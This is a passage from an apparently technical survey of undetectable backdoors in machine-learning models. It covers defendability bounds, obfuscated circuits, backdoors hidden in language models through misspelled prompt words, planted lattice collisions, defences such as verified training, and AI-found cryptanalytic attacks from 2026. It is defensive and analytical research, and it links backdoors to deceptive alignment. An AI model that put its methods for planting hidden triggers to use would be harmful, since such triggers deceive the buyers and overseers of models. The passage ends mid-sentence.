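With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of success depends on how flexible the class is. Flexibility is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class *shatters*. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling the inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least c" have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but no such rule gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work.

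For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

except that it never falls below ½, because the defender can always guess. The chance therefore tends to 1 exactly when dε tends to 0, which mathematicians write as ε = o(1/d). If d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, an attacker can hold the defender to about 50.05%.

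The attacker does well at the larger tolerance by spreading D over a shattered set and labelling its members by coin tosses. The class contains every possible labelling of that set, including the one that differs only at t. The altered labels are as random as the originals, so the defender cannot tell whether the labels were altered.

When the tolerance is small enough, the defender can win by relearning the function. The defender runs the given function on a random sample of inputs, uses only those results to predict its output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. A single prediction might be wrong, so the defender repeats this with fresh samples and answers that the function is the altered one if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

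With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. If the defender has g, each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which g differs from f. The other samples contain only f's original values, and a method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth predicts f(t) from each of them with an error rate of at most 0.5%. This error rate applies to random inputs, so the argument depends on t having been drawn at random. With a few thousand repetitions, the samples containing changed values are very unlikely to change the result of the vote.

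Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that avoids relearning. The defender draws one function at random from the class, strongly favouring functions that rarely disagree with the given one, and compares the two on the suspicious input. The error bound is only a logarithmic factor larger than with relearning. Both methods use the given function's overall behaviour to estimate what a more typical function would output on that input.

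### Efficient defences

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. A polynomial-time defender can instead use an efficient learning algorithm, if the class has one. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can take labelled random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a rule that is rarely wrong on new examples. Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is less than one over a suitable polynomial.

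The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a shared table of random bits. No efficient algorithm can learn a class of 2ⁿ functions from examples if their outputs are independent random bits from that table. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an altered function close enough to the original, and the defender wins. In a less trivial version, each function may also have one explicitly listed exception. The attacker can now always find a close enough function, but the defender only has to read the function's description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

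Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, branches on its value, and ends at a leaf labelled 0 or 1. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count how many different bits the tree reads on the suspicious input and reject the input if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once, and needs no other inputs.

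For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and an error rate of 1%, the defender rejects any input that makes the tree examine 17 or more different bits. A random input reaches any given leaf at that depth with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷, so even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, the defender would wrongly reject less than 1% of random inputs to an honest tree.

An altered tree, by contrast, has to send t to a deep leaf. The trees f and g disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as t in both trees, so these inputs can make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs. If t reaches a leaf at depth a in f and depth b in g, these inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. Because t was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed f, a is almost certainly small, so b must be large. With ε below 10⁻¹⁰, the altered tree exceeds the limit at least 99% of the time.

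This defence examines how the function computes its answer, and similar ideas can fail for other kinds of program. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so watching for a gate that receives a rare combination would not reveal the input where the formulas disagree. Rewriting the altered formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost never switches on, so a successful defence might have to rewrite formulas before inspecting them.

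Kaneko's result about backdoors that enter only through poisoned labels rests on the same connection between learning and defence. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from such labels has learned the rule, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can rerun the procedure and recover it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was as hard to learn as a lattice problem, neither did better than chance. The defender needs labelled triggers, however, and white-box access alone doesn't provide them.

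### Punctured keys and obfuscated programs

Boolean circuits of polynomial size have no efficient defence if two cryptographic tools exist. These circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and they can express any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a fixed length. In this proof, the attacker needs to change the output on a single input without leaving a recognizable trace in the code.

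The first tool is a *pseudorandom function*, a program C_K that uses a secret key K to assign a bit to every input. The bits look like independent coin tosses to an efficient tester who can query the program but doesn't have K. The function is *puncturable* if the owner of K can make a reduced key that gives the same bits everywhere except at one chosen input t. The bit at t still looks like a coin toss to a tester who has only the reduced key.

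Such functions can be built from any one-way function, using a construction that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published in 1986. It places K at the top of a tree and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into two new keys, one for the left branch and one for the right. Each new key produces two more in the same way. After n levels, every n-bit input has its own endpoint, reached by reading its bits as left or right turns. The reduced key for t consists of the n keys that lie just off the path to t. The path to any other input branches off from the path to t and passes through one of these keys, from which the function's value on that input can be computed, but none of these keys leads to t.

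The second tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing its behaviour. Suppose one program decides whether a number is even by dividing it by two, and another of equal size checks its last binary digit. An efficient tester given a scrambled version of one of them cannot tell which of the two was scrambled. The guarantee applies only to pairs of programs that give the same output on every input. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) constructed an obfuscator for all polynomial-size circuits from four hardness assumptions. Two concern noisy linear equations, one concerns a type of algebraic group, and one concerns very simple pseudorandom generators.

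The attacker in the proof makes D uniform, picks a random key K and lets f be the obfuscated version of C_K. After t is drawn at random, the attacker writes a program that uses the reduced key on every input except t and returns the stored bit 1 − C_K(t) on t. The attacker then obfuscates this program to get g, which differs from f only at t.

To show that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart, the proof introduces an intermediate function, f₁. It has the same construction as g, but its stored bit is the correct value, C_K(t). The argument then moves from the clean case to the altered one in three steps:

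(f, x) ≈ (f, t) ≈ (f₁, t) ≈ (g, t).

The first step replaces the fresh input x with t. Both are uniformly random strings chosen independently of f, so the two pairs have exactly the same distribution, and even a defender with unlimited computing power could not detect the change.

The second step replaces f with f₁. Before obfuscation, one program uses the full key and the other uses the reduced key and a stored bit, so their code is very different. But they give the same output on every input, including t. Once the attacker pads them to the same size, the obfuscator guarantees that no efficient defender can tell which one was obfuscated.

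The third step flips the stored bit, which a defender can't detect if the puncturable function is secure. Security here means that someone who has t and the reduced key can't tell the true value C_K(t) from a coin toss. If a defender's answers differed between the two, that person could tell them apart by storing the bit they were given in the program, obfuscating the result and showing it to the defender. The flipped value is also indistinguishable from a coin toss, because flipping a fair coin toss gives another fair coin toss. The defender therefore can't distinguish the true value from the flipped one.

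Each of the three differences is negligible or zero, so their sum is negligible. A polynomial-time defender therefore wins with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount, even though it has been given the only input, out of 2ⁿ, on which f and g disagree.

### An output with nothing to compare it to

The defender in this game has the complete code, the input and the output, and can run the program on any other input. But they don't know the value f would have given at t. The output of g doesn't reveal it, because f's values follow no pattern that an efficient tester could recognize, so a 1 would look as ordinary as a 0.

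The secret is therefore how the model differs from another one. Anyone with both f and g could run them on t and see the difference. A defender with the full key K could also find it by computing C_K(t) and comparing it with the model's output. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) suggests that a defender who watched the model being built might avoid the problem. This possibility is of interest because the paper studies backdoors as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only during training.

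A defender with unlimited computing power would also win almost every time. If a circuit's description has R bits, the class contains at most 2ᴿ functions, so its VC dimension is at most R. Here R grows only polynomially while ε = 2⁻ⁿ, so εR tends to zero and the defender can relearn the function and take a vote. The example is a clear case of intractable discrimination, because the code and the input contain enough information to determine the right answer with near certainty, but no polynomial-time method can extract it.

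The theorem is a worst-case result, in which the attacker chooses an f whose outputs look like coin tosses. Such a program would be useless for a task like approving loans, where a classifier has to follow patterns. A defender may be able to learn enough of those patterns to notice when one output doesn't fit. The proof rules out an efficient defence that works for every polynomial-size circuit, but leaves open how well particular classes can be defended. Christiano and colleagues single out circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with n. Under a standard cryptographic assumption these are not efficiently learnable, but nobody knows whether they are efficiently defendable.

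### Obfuscated neural networks and language models

Obfuscation can also hide a backdoor in a useful model from testers who are not given a trigger. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) start with a network trained by any method. They round its inputs to a fixed number of binary digits, convert the network to a Boolean circuit, obfuscate the circuit and turn the result back into a neural network. An honest supplier performs exactly these steps, while a dishonest one also adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscation.

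Converting the circuit back to a network requires some care because a network's output changes continuously with its input, whereas a binary digit jumps between 0 and 1. The construction therefore evaluates the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input with n coordinates and takes the median result. More than half of the copies are far enough from any jump to be read correctly, so the final network stays close to the original.

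The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator G that stretches λ bits to 2λ. The supplier picks a secret seed s and stores only y = G(s) in the circuit. The input's most significant digits, w, carry its ordinary meaning, while its least significant digits can hold a seed u and a signature σ. The altered circuit returns the attacker's chosen output if

G(u) = y and σ is a valid signature on w.

Otherwise it returns the same output as C. To activate the backdoor, the supplier writes s and a signature into the least significant digits of the input numbers, which changes each number only slightly. As in the black-box construction of 2022, the signature makes the backdoor non-replicable.

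The proof that the backdoor is undetectable replaces y with a truly random string of 2λ bits. An efficient tester cannot detect the replacement, because G is pseudorandom. G's outputs are only a tiny fraction of all strings of that length, so almost certainly no seed produces the random string. If none does, the extra condition can never be met, and the circuit behaves exactly like C. Obfuscation then makes this circuit indistinguishable from an honest circuit of the same size. An efficient tester therefore cannot distinguish the backdoored circuit from the honest one.

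Kalavasis and colleagues extend this to language models by putting an honest model and a malicious one inside the same obfuscated program. Text has no least significant digits, so the seed must be hidden in the wording of the prompt. They suggest, for example, that a correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need at least 128 suitable words. The theorem assumes that a method of hiding messages in prompts exists, but doesn't provide a practical one. This version also omits the signature, so anyone who extracts the seed from one triggered prompt can use it in others.

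The main objection is that even the clean models must contain obfuscated circuits. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such models less natural than the ones in their own work, and the constructions far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code rather than source code. They also accept that some restriction is needed, and in the published version they say it is unlikely that backdoors this strong can be planted in every training procedure.

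The proof still holds, but the objection limits where it applies. If every supplier obfuscated its models, a bank could not tell a backdoored one from the rest. But if most suppliers delivered ordinary networks, an obfuscated one would stand out. The bank still could not determine whether that model had a backdoor, but it could refuse to buy any obfuscated model.

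## What is hidden when clean and backdoored models are statistically almost the same?

An exhaustive search would eventually expose the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, because the weights of a backdoored network contain a pattern that clean networks almost never have. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has no such pattern. Their clean and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell them apart. The trainer can still do something with a backdoored network that no outsider using an efficient algorithm can.

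### Colliding inputs

With the backdoor key, the trainer can find distant inputs that produce almost the same output. Two different inputs x and x′ are *δ-colliding* for a model M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Collisions are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, since a large change to the input makes almost no difference to the output. An attacker could use them to cause false matches in a system that compares images by a network's outputs.

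The construction applies to networks that satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. The entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and training never changes them.
2. The remaining layers, which together compute a function g, roughly preserve distances: α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for some positive α and β.
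3. The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Engineers already use random matrices like A to compress data. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that such a matrix approximately preserves the distances between points chosen independently of it. The second constraint ensures that any collision arises in the first layer. It also excludes most classifiers, because they must compress their data again at the end to choose among a few classes.

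Without the third constraint, anyone could find collisions with ordinary linear algebra, because A has more columns than rows and so some non-zero vector v satisfies Av = 0. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, point out that limiting the size of the entries wouldn't prevent this, since an attacker can scale v down. Requiring whole numbers wouldn't prevent it either, since an attacker can scale v up until rounding hardly matters. Finding a collision becomes hard when the entries must be whole numbers and also stay within the size limit.

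### Planting the vector

The trainer first chooses the backdoor key, a vector z whose n entries are each randomly +1 or −1. For an ordinary random row a of the matrix, the inner product ⟨a, z⟩ typically has an absolute value of about √n. The trainer wants this value to be at most κ√n for every row, where κ is close to 2^(−n/m).

Drawing rows until one happened to qualify would take far too long. The trainer instead picks an allowed value b and draws the row from the normal distribution restricted to ⟨a, z⟩ = b. This is equivalent to drawing an ordinary row g and correcting it:

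a = g − ((⟨g, z⟩ − b)/n) · z.

The correction moves every entry by the same amount, typically about 1/√n, up or down according to the signs in z. With 10,000 columns, each weight moves by about 0.01, while the weights have a typical size of 1. The rest of the training is the same as for a clean network.

The trainer can produce a collision for any input x by adding z to it. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is tiny, the first layer gives almost the same result for both inputs, and the later layers cannot magnify the difference by more than a factor of β. Adding a multiple of z also works, but the difference grows in proportion.

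### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure what the key is worth by comparing its holder with everyone else. The *strength* of the backdoor is the ratio

(smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference between x and x + z).

A strength above 1 means that the key holder can produce closer collisions than any efficient outsider. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse what outsiders could do against their random-feature backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to the backdoor's misleading inputs and put its strength below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

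For the new backdoor, they proved two bounds, which hold when m grows as some power of n but more slowly than n itself. Up to logarithmic factors, the statistical distance between clean and backdoored networks is at most of order √(m/n). Under standard lattice assumptions, and leaving out constants and minor factors, the strength is at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β/α).

Suppose n = 10,000 and m = 100, so that n/m = 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms again, the statistical distance is about 0.1. If a coin toss decided which kind of network a tester received, the tester could identify it correctly at most about 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. The strength is about 10²⁷ if the later layers preserve distances exactly. Each layer that distorts distances reduces this figure, by a factor of up to 100 if the layer uses leaky ReLU, a common type of unit.

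This advantage comes from how small the planted vector makes the entries of Az. For a random sign vector, the entries are typically about 100 in size. The best known efficient search would bring them down to about 10, and the lattice assumption rules out any efficient search getting much below 1 as networks grow. With the planted vector, they are about 10⁻²⁸. These figures assume exact arithmetic. Standard 64-bit numbers carry only about 16 significant digits, so a real network would need higher precision to show such a small difference.

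A distance of order √(m/n) is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a quick test achieves an advantage of the same order. Planting the backdoor nearly eliminates each row's random variation in one of n directions, which lowers the sum of the row's squared entries by about 1 on average. In the example, the sum of all the squared weights in A averages 1,000,000 in a clean network and about 999,900 in a backdoored one. But the sum typically varies by about 1,400 between networks, so a tester using this sum would be right only about 51% of the time. Averaged over 2,000 separately trained networks from the same supplier, the shift would be visible at about three standard deviations.

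### Why outsiders cannot find a collision

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that finding a sign vector with an unusually small Az is as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices. Their proof shows how to use a fast method for the first problem to solve the second. Given any lattice, one scatters random points so widely that each point's position within its grid cell is almost uniformly random. These positions form the columns of a matrix that looks random, whatever the lattice was. If a sign vector nearly cancels the columns, adding and subtracting the original points according to its signs gives a result very close to a lattice point. That lattice point is nearer the origin than the starting vectors, and repeating the process gives shorter and shorter vectors.

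The 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues extends the hardness result to vectors with larger whole-number entries, which covers the difference between any two allowed inputs. Both results concern honest random matrices, but the hardness carries over to planted matrices because the two distributions are close. If an outsider's method finds collisions in backdoored networks with probability p, it also finds them in honest networks with probability at least about p². An efficient attack on the backdoored networks would therefore break the lattice assumption too.

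### What exhaustive search would find

A tester with unlimited computing power could try all 2ⁿ sign vectors and would find some with a tiny Az in honest and backdoored networks alike. In the example with 10,000 columns, suppose that κ is twice 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The chance that a given sign vector meets the condition is then about 1.6 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for one row and about 1.6¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for all 100 rows. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sign vectors, so an honest matrix has on average about 1.6¹⁰⁰ solutions, or more than 10²⁰.

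The number of solutions is also the only thing that distinguishes the two distributions. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that planting scales each matrix's probability in exact proportion to its number of solutions. The dishonest trainer is therefore 10% more likely than an honest one to produce a given matrix that has 10% more solutions than average. If every matrix had the same number, the distributions would be identical. The number varies mainly because of pairs of sign vectors that are almost at right angles, which are each only weakly correlated but very numerous. Even so, its variance divided by the square of its average is at most of order (m/n) · log(n/m) for large m, which keeps the distributions close.

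The same calculation shows that, given the finished matrix, every solution is equally likely to be the planted one, so a tester can't tell from the weights which solution the trainer holds. Even a tester who listed all 10²⁰ solutions could do no better than pick one at random.

The argument resembles earlier work on planted solutions. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) studied matrices of +1s and −1s in which m/n stays fixed as the matrix grows. When m/n is below a certain threshold, matrices without a planted vector still almost always have solutions, and no algorithm can distinguish planted matrices from unplanted ones with near certainty. This guarantee is weaker than statistical closeness because a tester might still do much better than guessing.

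### Experiments with clothing images

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. They trained a network to turn each 784-pixel image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar images. The first layer was a frozen matrix with 256 rows, and a penalty during training kept the later layers from distorting distances too much. A simple classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

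For the demonstration, they added a scaled-up copy of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The network's outputs for the original and altered pictures were much closer together than its outputs for the original and a picture of a different boot. To keep the altered pixels within the permitted range, they first had to make the images greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

This network is too small for the theorem to help much. Since n/m is about 3, 2^(n/m) is about 8, and the formula guarantees a strength well below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues didn't estimate the statistical distance for this network. They report that they could make the colliding outputs closer by several orders of magnitude, but this would sacrifice statistical closeness. If the planted vector reduced the first layer's inner products to a hundredth of their usual size, exhaustive search would almost certainly expose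 it, because no sign vector would do the same for an honestly generated matrix of this shape.

Bogdanov and colleagues also compared the planted vectors with the best ones that three search algorithms could find without knowing the backdoor, using matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. Multiplying a matrix A by its planted vector z gave a vector Az with a length between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The algorithms' best results had lengths between 0.03 and 0.13, at least roughly 100 million times longer. A standard statistical test of a backdoored matrix's rows showed nothing unusual. However, the planted vectors make Az far too short for an honest matrix, so the backdoor could be hidden only from testers with limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no efficient test would detect it, but they have no proof.

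### Identical weights with different histories

When the distributions are close, honestly trained networks of this class also contain colliding inputs, but an honest trainer doesn't know where they are. The main difference in the backdoored case is that the trainer knows one of the solutions, because they chose z before making the matrix.

Philosophers distinguish *intrinsic* properties, which a thing has in itself, from *extrinsic* ones, which depend on its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* describes David Lewis's test, in which perfect duplicates always share their intrinsic properties but can differ in extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ. Two identical padlocks have the same mechanism even if a stranger has a key to only one of them.

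Lewis's test applies almost literally to these networks. If the statistical distance is 0.1, honest and dishonest training runs can be paired so that 90% of the pairs have identical weights. Both networks in each of those pairs have the same colliding inputs, so having such inputs is an intrinsic property. The weights don't determine whether someone planted z, which is a fact about the network's history, or whether anyone knows z, which is a fact about people. If the trainer lost the only copy of z, nobody could exploit the backdoor any longer, even though the weights would be unchanged.

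Enough computation on the weights would reveal the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, but no amount would reliably show whether a trainer planted z in the newer kind of network. The newer case is therefore not one of intractable discrimination. The trainer either planted z or didn't, but the evidence would have to come from outside the network, such as from the trainer's records.

Shumow and Ferguson's *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual* describes a similar situation in a standard random-number generator. The generator used two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Because of the curve's structure, some number e must satisfy e·Q = P, however the designers chose Q. Anyone who knew e could use a block of the generator's output to narrow down its next internal state and predict later output. The standard didn't explain where Q came from. Users could be sure that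 e existed, but they couldn't tell whether anyone knew it.

Rogaway similarly attributed the security of hash functions, which do have collisions, to "humanity's inability to find a collision". With the planted matrix, only one person knows the answer, because that person chose it first and built the problem around it.

### Proof of ownership

Knowledge of z is therefore good evidence about a network's history. Under the lattice assumption, an outsider who studies the finished weights has only a negligible chance of finding a vector that works as well as z. Someone who presents such a vector almost certainly made the first layer or learned z from whoever did. If z leaked from a dishonest supplier, it would be strong evidence of tampering.

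Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest trainers could use this to prove that a model is theirs. The trainer plants a secret key z and reveals it only if a dispute arises. Anyone can then check the key with two queries to the network, and the true key always passes.

Once the trainer reveals z, however, anyone can present it. The trainer could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that one knows a secret without disclosing it. Bogdanov and colleagues expect such proofs to be practical here because the check is simple, though they have not built one. Even then, the proof would identify only the maker of the first layer. Another company could keep that layer, train new ones on top of it and sell the result, and z would still pass the check as long as the new layers roughly preserved distances.

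## What would reveal or remove the difference, and at what cost?

Four things could settle whether a particular model has a planted backdoor: an exhaustive search, the backdoor key, a trustworthy record of the training run, or an algorithm that solves the hard computational problem that keeps the backdoor hidden. An ordinary buyer probably has none of these, but may still be able to remove a backdoor's effects without learning whether there was one.

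### Exhaustive search and the key

Exhaustive search exposes any backdoor that leaves a rare pattern in the weights. In a random ReLU network with 1,000 coordinates and a secret direction that uses 30 of them, the tester would have to check about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ sets of coordinates. At 10¹⁸ sets a second, this would take nearly 10³² years. Even exhaustive search cannot expose the planted collisions of 2026, because honestly trained networks contain such collisions too.

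A buyer who has the backdoor key needs only two queries to show a decision flip. The buyer might get the key from an employee of the supplier or, if the trigger is the key itself, from one intercepted input.

Small changes to an input can also flip a clean network's decision, so a flipped decision does not always prove tampering. The key to the Fourier-feature backdoor is much stronger evidence, because a clean network almost never has a vector that fits the pattern.

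### Proving that a model is clean

A single working trigger proves that a model has a backdoor, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible trigger. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If so, no method of proof can give every clean model a short proof that it is clean.

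For some kinds of backdoor, a short proof of absence exists but is too hard to find. In the Fourier-feature network, a key s makes every ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ nearly a half-integer. Suppose someone finds an odd number r of hidden vectors that almost cancel when some are added and the rest subtracted:

± g₁ ± g₂ ± … ± gᵣ ≈ 0.

The inner product of this sum with any short vector s must then be close to zero. But adding and subtracting an odd number of half-integers always gives a half-integer, which is never zero. The network therefore has no short key, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

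A clean network with enough hidden units almost certainly contains such a combination, while a backdoored one does not. An efficient method for finding these combinations would therefore detect the backdoor, so the lattice assumption rules out any such method. Even if someone found a combination, it would exclude only this type of key.

### Records and verified training

A client with the data, the code and the random numbers could repeat the training run and compare the weights. This takes as much compute as the original training. The comparison could expose even a planted collision, but only if the client can trust the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their white-box backdoors stay hidden even if the supplier reveals the random numbers it used, because the numbers the supplier altered look just as random as honestly generated ones. A log of the raw random bits wouldn't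 help, since the supplier can work backward from the altered numbers to bits that would have produced them.

In verified training, the supplier gives the client a cryptographic proof that it ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. The client can check the proof with little work and does not have to repeat the training run. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes one version that uses a zk-SNARK, a short kind of zero-knowledge proof. An honest party must provide the random numbers.

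Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to secure the random numbers. The client can provide them, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly. The supplier could, for instance, derive every random number from a short seed using a public generator fixed in advance. The Fourier-feature pattern is so rare that, if the generator is sound, almost certainly none of the 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit seeds would produce it.

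Joint generation goes back to Manuel Blum's 1981 protocol for tossing a coin by telephone. Each party picks a random string and publishes a commitment, a sealed version that it can open later but can't change. Both parties then open their strings and combine them, writing 1 where the strings differ and 0 where they agree. The result is random if at least one party picked its string at random, because neither saw the other's string before committing. A party that dislikes the result can refuse to open its string and force a restart. But a thousand restarts would give a dishonest supplier only about a thousand random draws, far too few to find such a rare pattern.

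Because Bogdanov and colleagues alter only the randomness of the first layer, verified training with trusted random numbers would rule out their backdoor too. But producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more work than training alone, and Alam and Saalmann note that current techniques are not yet efficient enough for large models. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious problem when the client is paying for expertise as well as computing power, since the client then may not know which training algorithm to prescribe. A proof of honest training also doesn't protect against bad data, because a supplier who provides some of the training examples can poison them and then follow the algorithm exactly.

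### What the proofs assume

The constructions depend on different unproven assumptions:

| Construction | What hides the backdoor | Would exhaustive search expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | One-way functions, and testers who can't read the code | Yes, but reading the code is enough |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | Hardness of lattice problems, through Continuous Learning With Errors | Yes |
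| Random ReLU networks (2022) | Hardness of sparse PCA, through planted clique | Yes |
| Changed output on one known input (2024) | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | Yes |
| Obfuscated networks (2024) | Indistinguishability obfuscation and pseudorandom generators | Yes |
| Planted collisions (2026) | Statistical closeness, with no hardness assumption | No |

The planted collisions do need the lattice assumption for another purpose, which is to stop outsiders from finding collisions of their own.

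A backdoor can hide from queries even if one-way functions, the weakest assumption in the table, don't exist. If the simple parity-check backdoor uses a secret list of n bits, a tester who makes q queries has at most a q · 2⁻ⁿ chance of finding it, however powerful the tester's computer is. The signature scheme needs one-way functions to stop people who read the code or collect triggers from making new triggers.

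White-box backdoors that rely on computational hardness require P ≠ NP, though that assumption may not be enough. It means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but cannot be found in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, a tester could efficiently find, for example, the secret direction in the weights, because a candidate direction is easy to check.

But nobody knows whether P ≠ NP is sufficient. It guarantees only that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of a problem, and those instances might be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. A trainer needs to generate random instances that are almost always hard, together with their solutions. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described two possible worlds, neither of which has been ruled out, where P ≠ NP but this kind of cryptography fails. In "Heuristica", hard instances exist but nobody can generate them efficiently.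 In "Pessiland", people can generate hard instances but not ones to which they know the solution.

Lattice problems partly avoid this difficulty, because if they are hard in the worst case, the random instances used in cryptography are hard too. But the cryptography is secure only if even approximately short vectors are hard to find. That problem is probably not among the hardest in NP, so it could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

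If P equalled NP, perfect obfuscation would be possible but one-way functions would not exist. The proof about a changed output on one known input therefore has to assume that both obfuscation and one-way functions exist.

### Attacks found in 2026

Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that nobody expected neural networks to compromise a standardized cryptographic scheme. No neural network has done so yet, but in 2026 AI systems found several new attacks on related schemes.

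The most important assumption concerns Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST adopted two schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that rely on a structured version called Module-LWE. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by one of its internal Claude models, that in theory solves Module-LWE faster than experts had thought possible. According to Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?*, a group of cryptographers called CIRG describes the method as "galactic", meaning that it would need an impractical amount of computation at the sizes in use. *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (Jungco, 2026) also reports that the current standards hold.

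Module-LWE uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, so the attack doesn't automatically apply to the Fourier-feature backdoor, which assumes that lattice problems are hard for arbitrary lattices. A polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary lattices would refute that assumption even if it were too slow to run in practice, but a somewhat faster exponential-time algorithm would not.

A quantum attack on arbitrary lattices could undermine the 2022 proof, but the later proof relies on classical hardness, so the backdoor might still be hidden from testers with ordinary computers.

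Nine days earlier, the cryptographer Nigel Smart had released *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under his direction. The paper derives an algorithm whose running time, in favourable cases, is 2 to a power of roughly n/√(log n). The result depends on a theorem from other preprints. Even if that theorem is correct, the running time grows faster than any polynomial, so the algorithm wouldn't contradict the assumption behind the backdoor.

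According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, recovered a secret key for HAWK-256, a reduced version of the HAWK signature scheme intended as a challenge. This took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice and doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general. If a supplier had built a signature backdoor with HAWK-256, anyone who could read the verification key inside the network could now make triggers. A supplier could avoid this by choosing another scheme.

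Attackers can also exploit errors in a construction whose underlying assumption is sound. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find eight published constructions that fail in this way. One recurring error was using a different probability distribution from the one claimed, either in part of the construction or in its analysis. Backdoors face the same risk. For example, the Fourier-feature proof doesn't cover the approximate distribution that Collins and colleagues used in most of their tests.

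Large quantum computers would also threaten the obfuscation-based backdoors. Shor's algorithm, best known for factoring large numbers, would break the algebraic-group assumption in Jain, Lin and Sahai's obfuscator. No known quantum algorithm solves planted clique in polynomial time or breaks one-way functions in general.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

A user can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. In *randomized smoothing*, the user makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the model on each and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this for models that output a number between −1 and 1. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

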